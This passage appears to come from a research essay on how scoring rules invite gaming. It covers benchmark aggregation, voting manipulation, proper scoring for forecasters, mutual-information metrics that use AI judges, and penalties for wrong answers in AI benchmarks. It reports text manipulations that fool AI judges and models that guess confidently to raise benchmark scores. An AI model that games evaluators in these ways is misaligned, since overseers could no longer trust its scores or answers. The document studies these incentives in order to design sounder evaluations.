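Adding a model can reverse a ranking based on mean win rate. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. With no other models, A has a win rate of 60% and B has 40%. If a model C is added that comes last on the three tasks A wins but finishes between B and A on the other two, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7 of its 10. B moves into first place although neither model's scores have changed. A developer who can enter several models could add C for this purpose. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), which used HELM as its test case, called the mean win rate "unreliable and gameable". That is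 compatible with the results on rigging, because a rule that is hard to game by training on tasks can still be easy to game by choosing which models are compared.

Pairwise majority avoids the problem, since the comparison between A and B depends only on their scores. But it may fail to produce a ranking. If three tasks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks. Gordienko and colleagues found no such cycle at the top of either leaderboard, because on each, one model beat every other by a majority.

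The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. No rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences and keep the order of any two candidates independent of the rest, unless it copies one voter's ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this result to AI evaluation in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*. In BenchBench, their collection of seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the overall ranking was more sensitive to irrelevant changes when model rankings differed more across tasks. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and the rankings found in practice may not produce the conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies cases in which the models can be placed along a single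 line and each ranking peaks at one point on it, which makes consistent aggregation possible.

Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, eventually replaced the win rate with the mean. It explained that the win rate depends on which models are compared and that small changes in a task score can reverse ranks. On its new leaderboard of five tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Its lead came mainly from a high score in mathematics, and other models were best on the remaining four tasks. The result shows how much one task can matter under the mean, though there is no suggestion that Google gamed the mathematics task.

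### A formula that lets a few tasks dominate

Other formulas can give a handful of tasks even more influence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited benchmarks that ask AI systems to make existing software run faster. One of these, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. On each task, it divides the speedup the system achieved by the speedup from an expert's solution, so a system that matches the expert gets a ratio of 1. It raises any ratio below 0.001 to that floor, then takes the harmonic mean:

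score = number of tasks ÷ sum of (1 ÷ ratio)

A task on which the system matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the floor adds 1,000. Beating the expert always reduces a task's contribution by less than 1. A system that achieves twice the expert's speedup on 497 tasks and hits the floor on the other one therefore scores 0.40, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by a system that achieves half the expert's speedup on every task.

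Most failures carry a penalty far smaller than 999 units. The benchmark scores a failed attempt as if the system had left the program unchanged. The typical expert solution makes a program about 2.3 times faster, so a typical failure adds about 2.3 to the sum. A failed attempt reaches the floor only if the expert made the program at least 1,000 times faster.

Chen and colleagues examined eight systems and found that each one's ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of its sum. One task accounted for a third of the sum for Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked first. When they raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2, six of the eight systems changed rank and Opus 4.5 fell to third. They do not propose 0.5 as the right floor, and they accept that a benchmark may reasonably punish severe slowdowns. But they object that readers cannot tell whether a system ranks high because it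 did well across the benchmark or because it avoided a few very bad results.

The audit did not study gaming, but its figures imply that this leaderboard would be easy to game. The system in seventh place scored 0.102, so its sum was about 4,860. Matching the expert on its ten worst tasks, 2% of the benchmark, would have cut the sum to 2,030 or less and raised the score to at least 0.245, above the 0.225 of Opus 4.5. The same is true of every system except the one in last place.

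Chen and colleagues also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a similar benchmark that scores a system by the share of tasks on which it at least matches the expert. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of systems differently, and GPT-5 ranked second on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO. Scoring both by GSO's rule reduced the number of differing pairs to 6, so the scoring rule explains only part of the difference.

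### Manipulation in voting theory

Gordienko and colleagues took their framework from the study of elections, with tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. Training a model on a task corresponds to bribing a voter to move that candidate up the ballot. Voting theorists also study voters who submit false ballots to get a result they prefer.

Suppose three judges rank four candidates with the Borda count, a positional scoring rule that gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place. Two judges rank them A, B, C, D. The third honestly ranks them B, A, C, D, so A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third judge dishonestly ranks A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

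The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If there are at least three possible winners, every such rule can reward a voter for misreporting their preferences, unless one voter always decides the result. The theorem does not show how often this happens or how hard it is to exploit.

The theorem on strategic voting is a poor guide to benchmarks, because tasks have no preferences to misreport. The theorem makes an exception for rules that let one voter decide, since they give nobody a reason to lie, but a benchmark whose ranking depended on a single task would be the easiest to rig. The theorem also isn't needed to show that a developer who trains on enough tasks can climb any leaderboard that rewards higher scores.

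Manipulation can also succeed without doing much harm. In *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) simulated elections in which one voter knew everyone else's ballot and voted strategically. They tested 15 positional scoring rules and measured welfare by how highly the voters really ranked the winner. Manipulation usually lowered welfare. It did the most damage under rules that heavily penalize low placings, because a single voter could veto a popular candidate by ranking it last, much as one very low task score can drag down a system's overall score under the harmonic mean. Rules that heavily reward first places lost little welfare to manipulation, but they tended to choose poor winners even when everyone voted honestly, though they did well when the ballots were noisy versions of one true order.

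Some earlier studies that Ianovski and colleagues review are more favourable to strategic voting. Lehtinen simulated elections in which voters had imperfect information and could all vote strategically. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, strategic voting raised the chance of electing the candidate with the highest total welfare from about 35% to as much as 95%. Voters with strong preferences changed the result more than those who were nearly indifferent, so the outcome reflected how much people cared. Lu and colleagues simulated a group of manipulators under the Borda count and found that they often had a high chance of changing the winner but never reduced the honest voters' welfare by more than 5%. The manipulators were most likely to succeed with a candidate whom many honest voters already liked. Neither result is very reassuring about benchmarks,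 because training on the test data adds no information about which model is better.

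## Rules that reward honest forecasts, and where they fail

Nearly every voting rule can reward a voter for misstating their preferences. Evaluators of forecasts have an advantage because they can wait to see what happens, which lets them use a proper scoring rule.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters always get a higher expected score by reporting their true belief than by reporting anything else. The expected score is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, so honest reporting maximizes it even when those probabilities are wrong.

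The best-known examples are the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule. Let y be the reported probability of rain. In the version used here, where higher scores are better, the Brier rule gives 1 − (1 − y)² if it rains and 1 − y² if it stays dry. The logarithmic rule gives the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, which is ln y if it rains and ln(1 − y) if it stays dry. A simpler rule awards that probability itself. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast events, uses this "naive" rule as an example of one that is not proper. The table shows how each rule scores a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%.

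| Rule | Report | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Brier | 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Logarithmic | 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Naive | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Naive | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Under the Brier rule, the honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79, while reporting 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. Exaggerating gains 0.08 if it rains but loses 0.32 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, exaggerating lowers the expected score by 0.15. Under the naive rule, it raises the expected score, and reporting 100% would raise it further.

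For any belief p, the expected Brier score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²

The report affects only the last term, the square of the gap between report and belief. Misreporting therefore never raises the expected score, and M is zero for this kind of gaming. The evaluator needs only the outcome, not an audit, which would be difficult anyway because nobody else can observe what the forecaster believes.

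But small misreports are penalized very little. Exaggerating by one percentage point lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Suppose the forecaster also gains r, from something other than the score, for each unit of exaggeration z. The net gain is then rz − z², which is the one-direction model with k = 2. The best shift is r/2, so honesty is optimal only if r is zero.

A proper rule also doesn't control which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a forecaster who wants a high average should avoid uncertain events. Even someone who knows the true probability expects a Brier score of only 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 for a coin toss and 0.84 for an event with a probability of 20% or 80%. A forecaster with an average of 0.84 should therefore skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%,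 however much they know about it.

Adding up scores instead of averaging them can create the opposite problem. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. Metaculus now hides the community forecast early in many tournament questions. Scoring people relative to each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for them not to share.

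### Prizes for rank

Many contests pay only the forecasters with the highest scores. Suppose the forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely has one rival, who reports 80%, and the higher Brier score wins. An honest report gives the forecaster a 30% chance of winning, because the rival wins whenever it rains. Reporting 90% lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.04 but raises their chance of winning to 70%, because they then win whenever it rains.

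The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, imagine an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting a probability above 90% or below 10%.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He told Kaggle in an interview that he had modelled both the games and the entries his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

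To measure the incentive, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions under Metaculus's rule at the time. When the forecaster was honest, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast in the best way they tried raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. They ran 5,000 simulations for each distortion, so each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The two figures for distortion are also probably slightly too high, because each is the best of many results. With about ten questions, the incentive to distort any one forecast was much weaker.

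Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The table applies this to the forecaster who believes 70% and whose rival reports 80%.

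| Contest | Report | Chance of winning if it rains | Chance if dry | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 70% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Highest score wins | 90% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| ELF lottery | 70% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| ELF lottery | 90% | 51.5% | 41.5% | 48.5% |

Honesty is the best strategy in the lottery because forecasters cannot change their rivals' scores. They can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, and under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gives the highest expected score.

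The drawback is that skill barely affects who wins. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, nobody's chance of winning among n forecasters can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this method guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the events as independent.

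Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure of choosing, from 100 forecasters, one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Frongillo and colleagues' improved bound shows that about 444,000 events would be enough for the lottery. If everyone were honest regardless of the prize, choosing the highest total score would need at most about 1,500. Fewer might be enough in either case, but Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number the lottery needs can grow in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, while the honest benchmark grows only with log n. They also propose a compromise in which a small change in a report has only a small effect on anyone's chance of winning. Forecasters may still shade their reports slightly, but they never benefit from large misreports, and the number of events needed again grows only with log n.

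These lotteries also need scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, which rules out the logarithmic rule. Sempere and Lawsen add that a lottery won't remove the incentive to exaggerate if forecasters care more about being known as the best than about the prize. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous.

Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the evaluator. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This is plausible, since an average of forecasts from people who know different things tends to be too cautious. But an evaluator with honest forecasts can correct for this caution when averaging them, and Witkowski and colleagues note that such methods consistently beat simple averages.

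### What the platforms do now

Metaculus has changed how it divides prize money but has not adopted a lottery. Under its old system, prizes rose exponentially with scores, and Sylvain writes in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that a single user sometimes won more than 90% of the money. Since March 2024, each forecaster's share has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, or zero if the total is negative. The Peer score compares a forecaster's logarithmic scores with everyone else's.

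Metaculus also considered making prizes proportional to the scores themselves, which would have preserved the incentives of a proper rule more closely. But Sylvain reports in *New Tournament Scoring* that this spread the money too thinly to reward excellence. When Metaculus applied the new rule to past tournaments, the best forecaster received 21% of the money on average, down from 41%, and the top ten received 73%, up from 61%.

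Squaring still rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is the square of its average plus its variance. Over n independent questions, the square of the average grows with n² and the variance only with n, so risk matters less as n grows. This fits Metaculus's view that the method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. In a short tournament, a forecaster who expects a negative total has nothing to lose by gambling.

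Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, had a flaw in its scoring rule that had nothing to do with prizes. It multiplied each forecaster's score by the share of the question's duration for which they had a forecast in place. If a question resolved early, it counted only the days up to that point. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and cannot happen later, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks count as the whole question. If it doesn't, they count as only 2/52 of it. In terms of the Brier penalty, which is 1 minus the score used above, the best report for those two weeks minimises

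0.1(1 − y)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × y²

A forecaster who believes 10% has reason to report 0.1/(0.1 + 0.035), or 74%. Sempere and Lawsen also claim that someone who believes 1% could have reason to report 99.86% on the first day of a two-year question. Their own formula gives 88%, which is still far above the forecaster's belief.

The remedy is to count every day the question was scheduled to stay open. The two weeks then count equally whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus does this by scoring the days after an early resolution as zero. The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during a US government forecasting tournament, where other participants voted against a correction. It also said its in-house platform for top forecasters used a proper rule. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked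 Questions (FAQ)* still describes multiplying the relative Brier score by participation, measured as a percentage of "possible days". Whether the flaw remains depends on whether those include the scheduled days after an early resolution.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of high inflation may lead people to spend their money before it loses value, which pushes prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, examines what happens when an expert is scored on an event that the forecast can influence.

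In Chan's "drift" model, an event has a true probability of p before anyone makes a forecast. When the expert reports y, the probability moves a fraction d of the way towards the report and becomes dy + (1 − d)p. The evaluator scores the expert and can also audit them, and the expert pays a fine of c if the audit catches a misreport. The probability of being caught, s, is zero for an honest report and rises with the gap between y and p. The expert's expected payoff is their expected score under the new probability minus the expected fine, sc.

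Proper rules give higher scores on average for predictable events. An honest expert has an expected Brier score of 0.79 when the probability is 70%, but 1 when the event is certain, so an expert who can push a 70% event closer to certainty has a reason to do it. A tiny exaggeration of the honest report has almost no effect on the forecast's accuracy or the risk of a fine, while the benefit of making the event more predictable starts at once. Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule and any fine, an expert can do better by slightly changing the honest report, unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely.

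With the Brier rule and a detection probability of s = ½q(y − p)², where q measures how sensitive the audit is, Chan finds the expert's best report:

y = p + d(2p − 1)/(qc + 2 − 4d)

This holds as long as the denominator is positive, and the report cannot go below 0 or above 1. The shift has the same form, r/k, as in the one-direction model. The reward, r = d(2p − 1), comes from the expert's influence. The audit adds qc to k, which makes the shift smaller but never zero. The table shows the results for p = 70%, d = ½ and q = 2.

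| Fine c | Expert's report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 71% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 70.05% |

A fine of 10 is ten times the difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores. Chan also compared the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules numerically. In the drift model, no single rule kept the expert closest to the truth for every value of p.

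Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat k whatever happens, instead of paying for accuracy. The expected payoff is then k − sc. Making the event more predictable no longer earns the expert anything, so the expert only wants to avoid the fine, and the honest report does this best. Any positive fine is enough in the model.

This scheme depends on the audit being able to tell how far the report was from the true probability. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes some knowledge of that probability, and that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one. An evaluator who knew the probability in advance would hardly need the expert. The scheme makes more sense if the audit can uncover the expert's real belief afterwards, for instance through a court order for internal documents, a possibility Chan mentions. Even then, a flat payment gives the expert no reason to work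 at forming a good belief. Chan also doubts that the idea would work for algorithms, because it is unclear how to fine one. The section on audits and fines discusses how often to audit and how large fines must be.

It is also unclear what counts as honest when every forecast changes the outcome. In Chan's other model, "reversion", extreme forecasts make an event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. If the probability before the forecast is 70%, a forecast of 70% lowers it to 66.8%, whereas a forecast of 67.5% lowers it to exactly 67.5%. Chan's definition treats 67.5% as a misreport because it differs from the original probability, and the flat payment with an audit would discourage it. However, someone acting on the forecast would probably prefer 67.5%.

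### Scoring reports that nobody can check

Some judgments, such as reviews of scientific papers, may never be proved right or wrong. Peer prediction scores each of these reports by comparing it with someone else's report on the same subject. Rewarding simple agreement would encourage everyone to give the most common answer, so many of these methods use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one report helps predict another.

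Suppose two reviewers each call half of all papers good, and their verdicts match 80% of the time. Both say "good" for 40% of papers and both say "bad" for another 40%, and each of the two possible disagreements accounts for 10%. If their verdicts were unrelated, all four combinations would occur 25% of the time. One kind of mutual information, based on what statisticians call total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

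½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30

If the first reviewer replaces half of their verdicts with coin flips, this falls to 0.15. If they call every paper good, it falls to zero. Both are cases of the data-processing inequality, which holds that altering a report cannot increase its mutual information with another report unless the alteration draws on extra information about that other report. An agent who only rewords, pads or distorts the information they have therefore cannot gain by doing so.

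The inequality does not guarantee honesty. If the first reviewer reverses every verdict, the mutual information is still 0.30, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. Two reviewers who secretly agree to base their verdicts on the first letter of the title would get the highest possible score.

Applying this to free text is harder, since no one can list every possible review and its probability. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, get round this by asking an AI model whether two texts come from the same source. They show it real pairs and shuffled pairs, and calculate

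share of real pairs it recognises + share of shuffled pairs it recognises − 1

A model that guesses at random scores zero. In the example of the two reviewers, a model that says "same paper" whenever the verdicts match would correctly label 80% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, which again gives 0.30. In general, this method gives a lower bound on the true mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo call the measure TVD-MI.

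They prefer total variation to the more familiar Shannon version because it is easier to certify from limited data. If the evaluator assumes nothing about how the texts are distributed, doubling the sample raises the maximum Shannon information that can be reliably certified by only two bits. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the maximum that can be reliably certified is very close to 1 even for small samples.

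The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but evaluators can only estimate it. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues derived a limit on how much manipulation can still raise the expected score. Let ε be the largest gap between the expected score and the true mutual information, across the original texts and every manipulation the agent might use. A manipulated text's expected score can be at most ε above its true information, and the original's can be at most ε below its own. Manipulation cannot add true information, so it can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. If it destroys more than 2ε of information, the expected score must fall.

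Suppose the original shares 0.30 with the reference and ε is 0.05. The original will score at least 0.25. A manipulation that lowers the true figure to 0.19 can score at most 0.24, so it cannot raise the score. One that lowers the true figure to 0.25 could score as much as 0.30, so it might raise the score. One that leaves the true figure unchanged, such as a change of style, could raise the score by up to 0.10.

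The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and ε may be large because it has to cover the worst manipulation available. Checking the metric on ordinary texts doesn't show how accurate it is on manipulated ones. Those may be unlike anything the AI model has handled well before, and an agent seeking a higher score will look for texts the model misjudges. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a small ε is a strong assumption, and they rely on experiments rather than calculating a value for it.

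The researchers tested TVD-MI on whole texts and developed a version that breaks the reference into separate statements. An AI model judges whether the candidate text supports each statement, and the metric subtracts the candidate's support for statements from an unrelated reference. Generic filler gains little because it tends to support both sets of statements equally. The table compares both versions with GEM, an older metric that measures how much a candidate helps a language model predict the reference, and with two of the study's AI judges.

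| Metric | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Loss of information it missed (of 37 tests) | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-level | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| TVD-MI, whole text | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 | 5 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 19 | 5 | 0.26 to 0.63 |

The zeros in the first column don't by themselves show that a metric resists manipulation. A metric that produced random numbers would nearly always pass, because its average score would seldom rise significantly. The second column guards against this by counting the times a metric failed to lower its score for texts that had lost information. Whole-text TVD-MI failed to do so 15 times, so some of its resistance to manipulation may be insensitivity. The statement-level metric did well in both columns. Claude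 Haiku 4.5 was much easier to fool as a judge than as part of that metric, which suggests that what the model is asked matters a great deal.

The drawback is a weaker match with human ratings. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed list of manipulations, and they call for future tests in which an adversary searches for new ones.

For each of ten translation, summarisation and peer-review tasks, Robertson and Koyejo prompted an AI model to respond in about 30 ways, some faithful and others lazy or deceptive. They then measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response, where 50% is chance. Under TVD-MI, the faithful pair scored higher 70% to 77% of the time on translation and summarisation but only 54% of the time on peer review.

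On one summarisation task, they also altered the texts in four ways, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or adding a string of Xs. TVD-MI fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%. AI judges scored between 54% and 67% when they could see the source and between 46% and 51% when they could not. The altered texts also received higher TVD-MI scores on average, with changes of case raising them by 0.07. Changing case adds no information about the source, so this rise presumably reflects the kind of estimation error that ε measures.

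A false text can still have high mutual information. On a set of news articles, Robertson and Koyejo prompted for summaries that included conspiracy theories, and these scored 0.62 on TVD-MI, almost as high as the human-written summaries at 0.64. The AI judge with access to the source did far worse, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.70 and the human summaries 0.23. An agent could also fill a response with details from the source, useful or not, to make it easier to match with other responses. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this, and the data-processing inequality does not protect against it, because the agent is adding shared information.

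## Penalties for wrong answers

Mutual information is a substitute for the truth when nobody can check a report. An evaluator who can mark answers right or wrong can discourage bluffing more simply, by deducting points for mistakes.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. If an agent has a probability p of being right, its answer earns on average

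p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than a blank, when

p > c/(1 + c)

The table gives the threshold for each of four penalties and the average value of an answer when an agent is 60% or 80% sure of it.

| Penalty c | Threshold | Value if 60% sure | Value if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

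An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t can set the penalty c to t/(1 − t). Other scales create the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −τ for a wrong one, where τ is the threshold. Dividing these scores by 1 − τ gives 1, 0 and −c. An evaluator can also reward blanks instead of penalising mistakes.

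If the agent knows its chance of being right and cares only about its expected score, the deduction brings M to zero for guesses below the threshold. Unlike a strictly proper rule, which elicits the agent's level of confidence, the deduction shows only whether that confidence reaches the threshold.

Exams often set the penalty so that a blind guess earns nothing on average. With five options, that means a quarter of a point and a threshold of 20%. A student who can rule out just one option has a 25% chance and should answer. But if every student answers every question, the deduction has no effect on the ranking. With R right answers out of N, the score is

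R − c(N − R) = (1 + c)R − cN

which rises in step with R. A penalty can change who comes first only if someone leaves blanks.

### Negative marking in exams

Madotto (2024) explains in *Guessing and Gender Bias in Multiple-Choice Quizzes with Negative Marking* that, without a penalty, rational students will attempt even questions they know nothing about. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment with practice questions from the SAT II history tests, which US students took for university admission. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but when there was one, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew the material as well and were just as confident. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

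Risk aversion is part of the explanation. On a five-option question, a student with a 25% chance of being right gains a sixteenth of a point on average by answering, but loses a quarter of a point three times out of four. According to VoxEU, negative marking should measure ability more accurately but puts risk-averse students at a disadvantage. In the SAT II experiment, however, differences in risk preferences explained less than half of the gap between men and women.

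Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, found a similar gap in about 10,000 maths tests. A wrong answer always scored 0, while a blank scored 0 on half the questions and 1 on the other half. Women left significantly more blanks than men when blanks earned a point, which lowered their final scores. The gap was wider among older and more able participants.

Perrone and Funk, however, found in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* that penalties did not harm women. They gave more than 500 students at a Spanish university a microeconomics exam with penalties on only one of its two parts, and randomly assigned different versions of it. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, which uses Turkish admissions data, found that the direction of the gender gap in blank answers depends on the subject. The gap reversed in literature,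 as did the gap in how men and women rated their own ability in the subject. Self-assessment is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, alongside attitudes to risk.

The number of options per question can also affect how many questions candidates answer. WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) describes an exam that had fewer options per question in 2015 than in 2014, which improves the odds of a guess. Candidates answered an average of nine more questions each, although a comparison of two years can't rule out other causes. Men and women skipped about equally often overall, but women skipped more than men in the top half of the scores, and men skipped more than women in the bottom fifth. The researchers suggested reducing or abolishing the penalty.

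Negative marking probably does reward willingness to guess, but whether this favours men seems to vary from exam to exam. The College Board dropped the SAT's quarter-point deduction in 2016, saying it wanted students to give their best answer to every question. Under the old rule, a student who could rule out even one option was better off guessing, so the deduction mostly lowered the scores of students who hadn't worked this out or disliked the risk.

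### The case for penalties in AI benchmarks

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading is one reason the problem persists. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores no better than a mistake. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher than the one that doesn't. Developers who compete on benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair answer that contains errors.

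"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that adding special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. It proposes changing those benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer and tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a given threshold. Some exams, including India's JEE entrance exam, already explain their deductions in the instructions. If benchmarks don't state their thresholds, a developer has to settle on one level of caution, which will be wrong for some of them. A model that is told the threshold could in principle do well on all of them. The paper misstates one of its examples, giving a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75% when its formula gives 3.

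The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and uses the correct figure. It also adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested four models with and without a safeguard that checks whether two attempts at each question are consistent. The table shows accuracy when the prompt stated no rule, and the net score when it stated a penalty of 1.

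| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would include the safeguard if judged on the net score, but leave it out if judged on accuracy. The safeguard raised the net score even when the prompt didn't mention a penalty, so the deduction alone is enough to create this incentive. Stating the penalty in the prompt also raised net scores without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

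Accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order when one declines to answer more often. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer most of the time. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

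Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Their results also show that the models followed the rule poorly, since at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models in the *Nature* experiment at least abstained more as the threshold rose, but smaller models may not. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. An evaluator looking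 only at abstention rates might have concluded that the models had become careful, when they were mostly reacting to the wording.

The models' poor knowledge of their own chances only partly explains this. Moon also showed them a candidate answer and told them the probability that it was correct, so they just had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means strictly following the rule.

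Larger models have had trouble as well. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them 100 points, which implies a confidence threshold of 99%, and describes its study as one of "penalty-blind" prompting. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated a penalty and asked models how confident they were. Moon reports that abstention hardly changed with the penalty, but that applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved the results. In *I-CALM* (2026), which set out payoffs in the prompt, models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, according to Moon, although a rational agent would treat the two as interchangeable.

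One remedy is for the developer, rather than the model, to decide which answers to withhold. The developer estimates the probability that each answer is right and withholds those below the threshold, which guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers. When Moon tried this, it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But the method depends on good estimates. When it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%.

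### Benchmarks that deduct for errors

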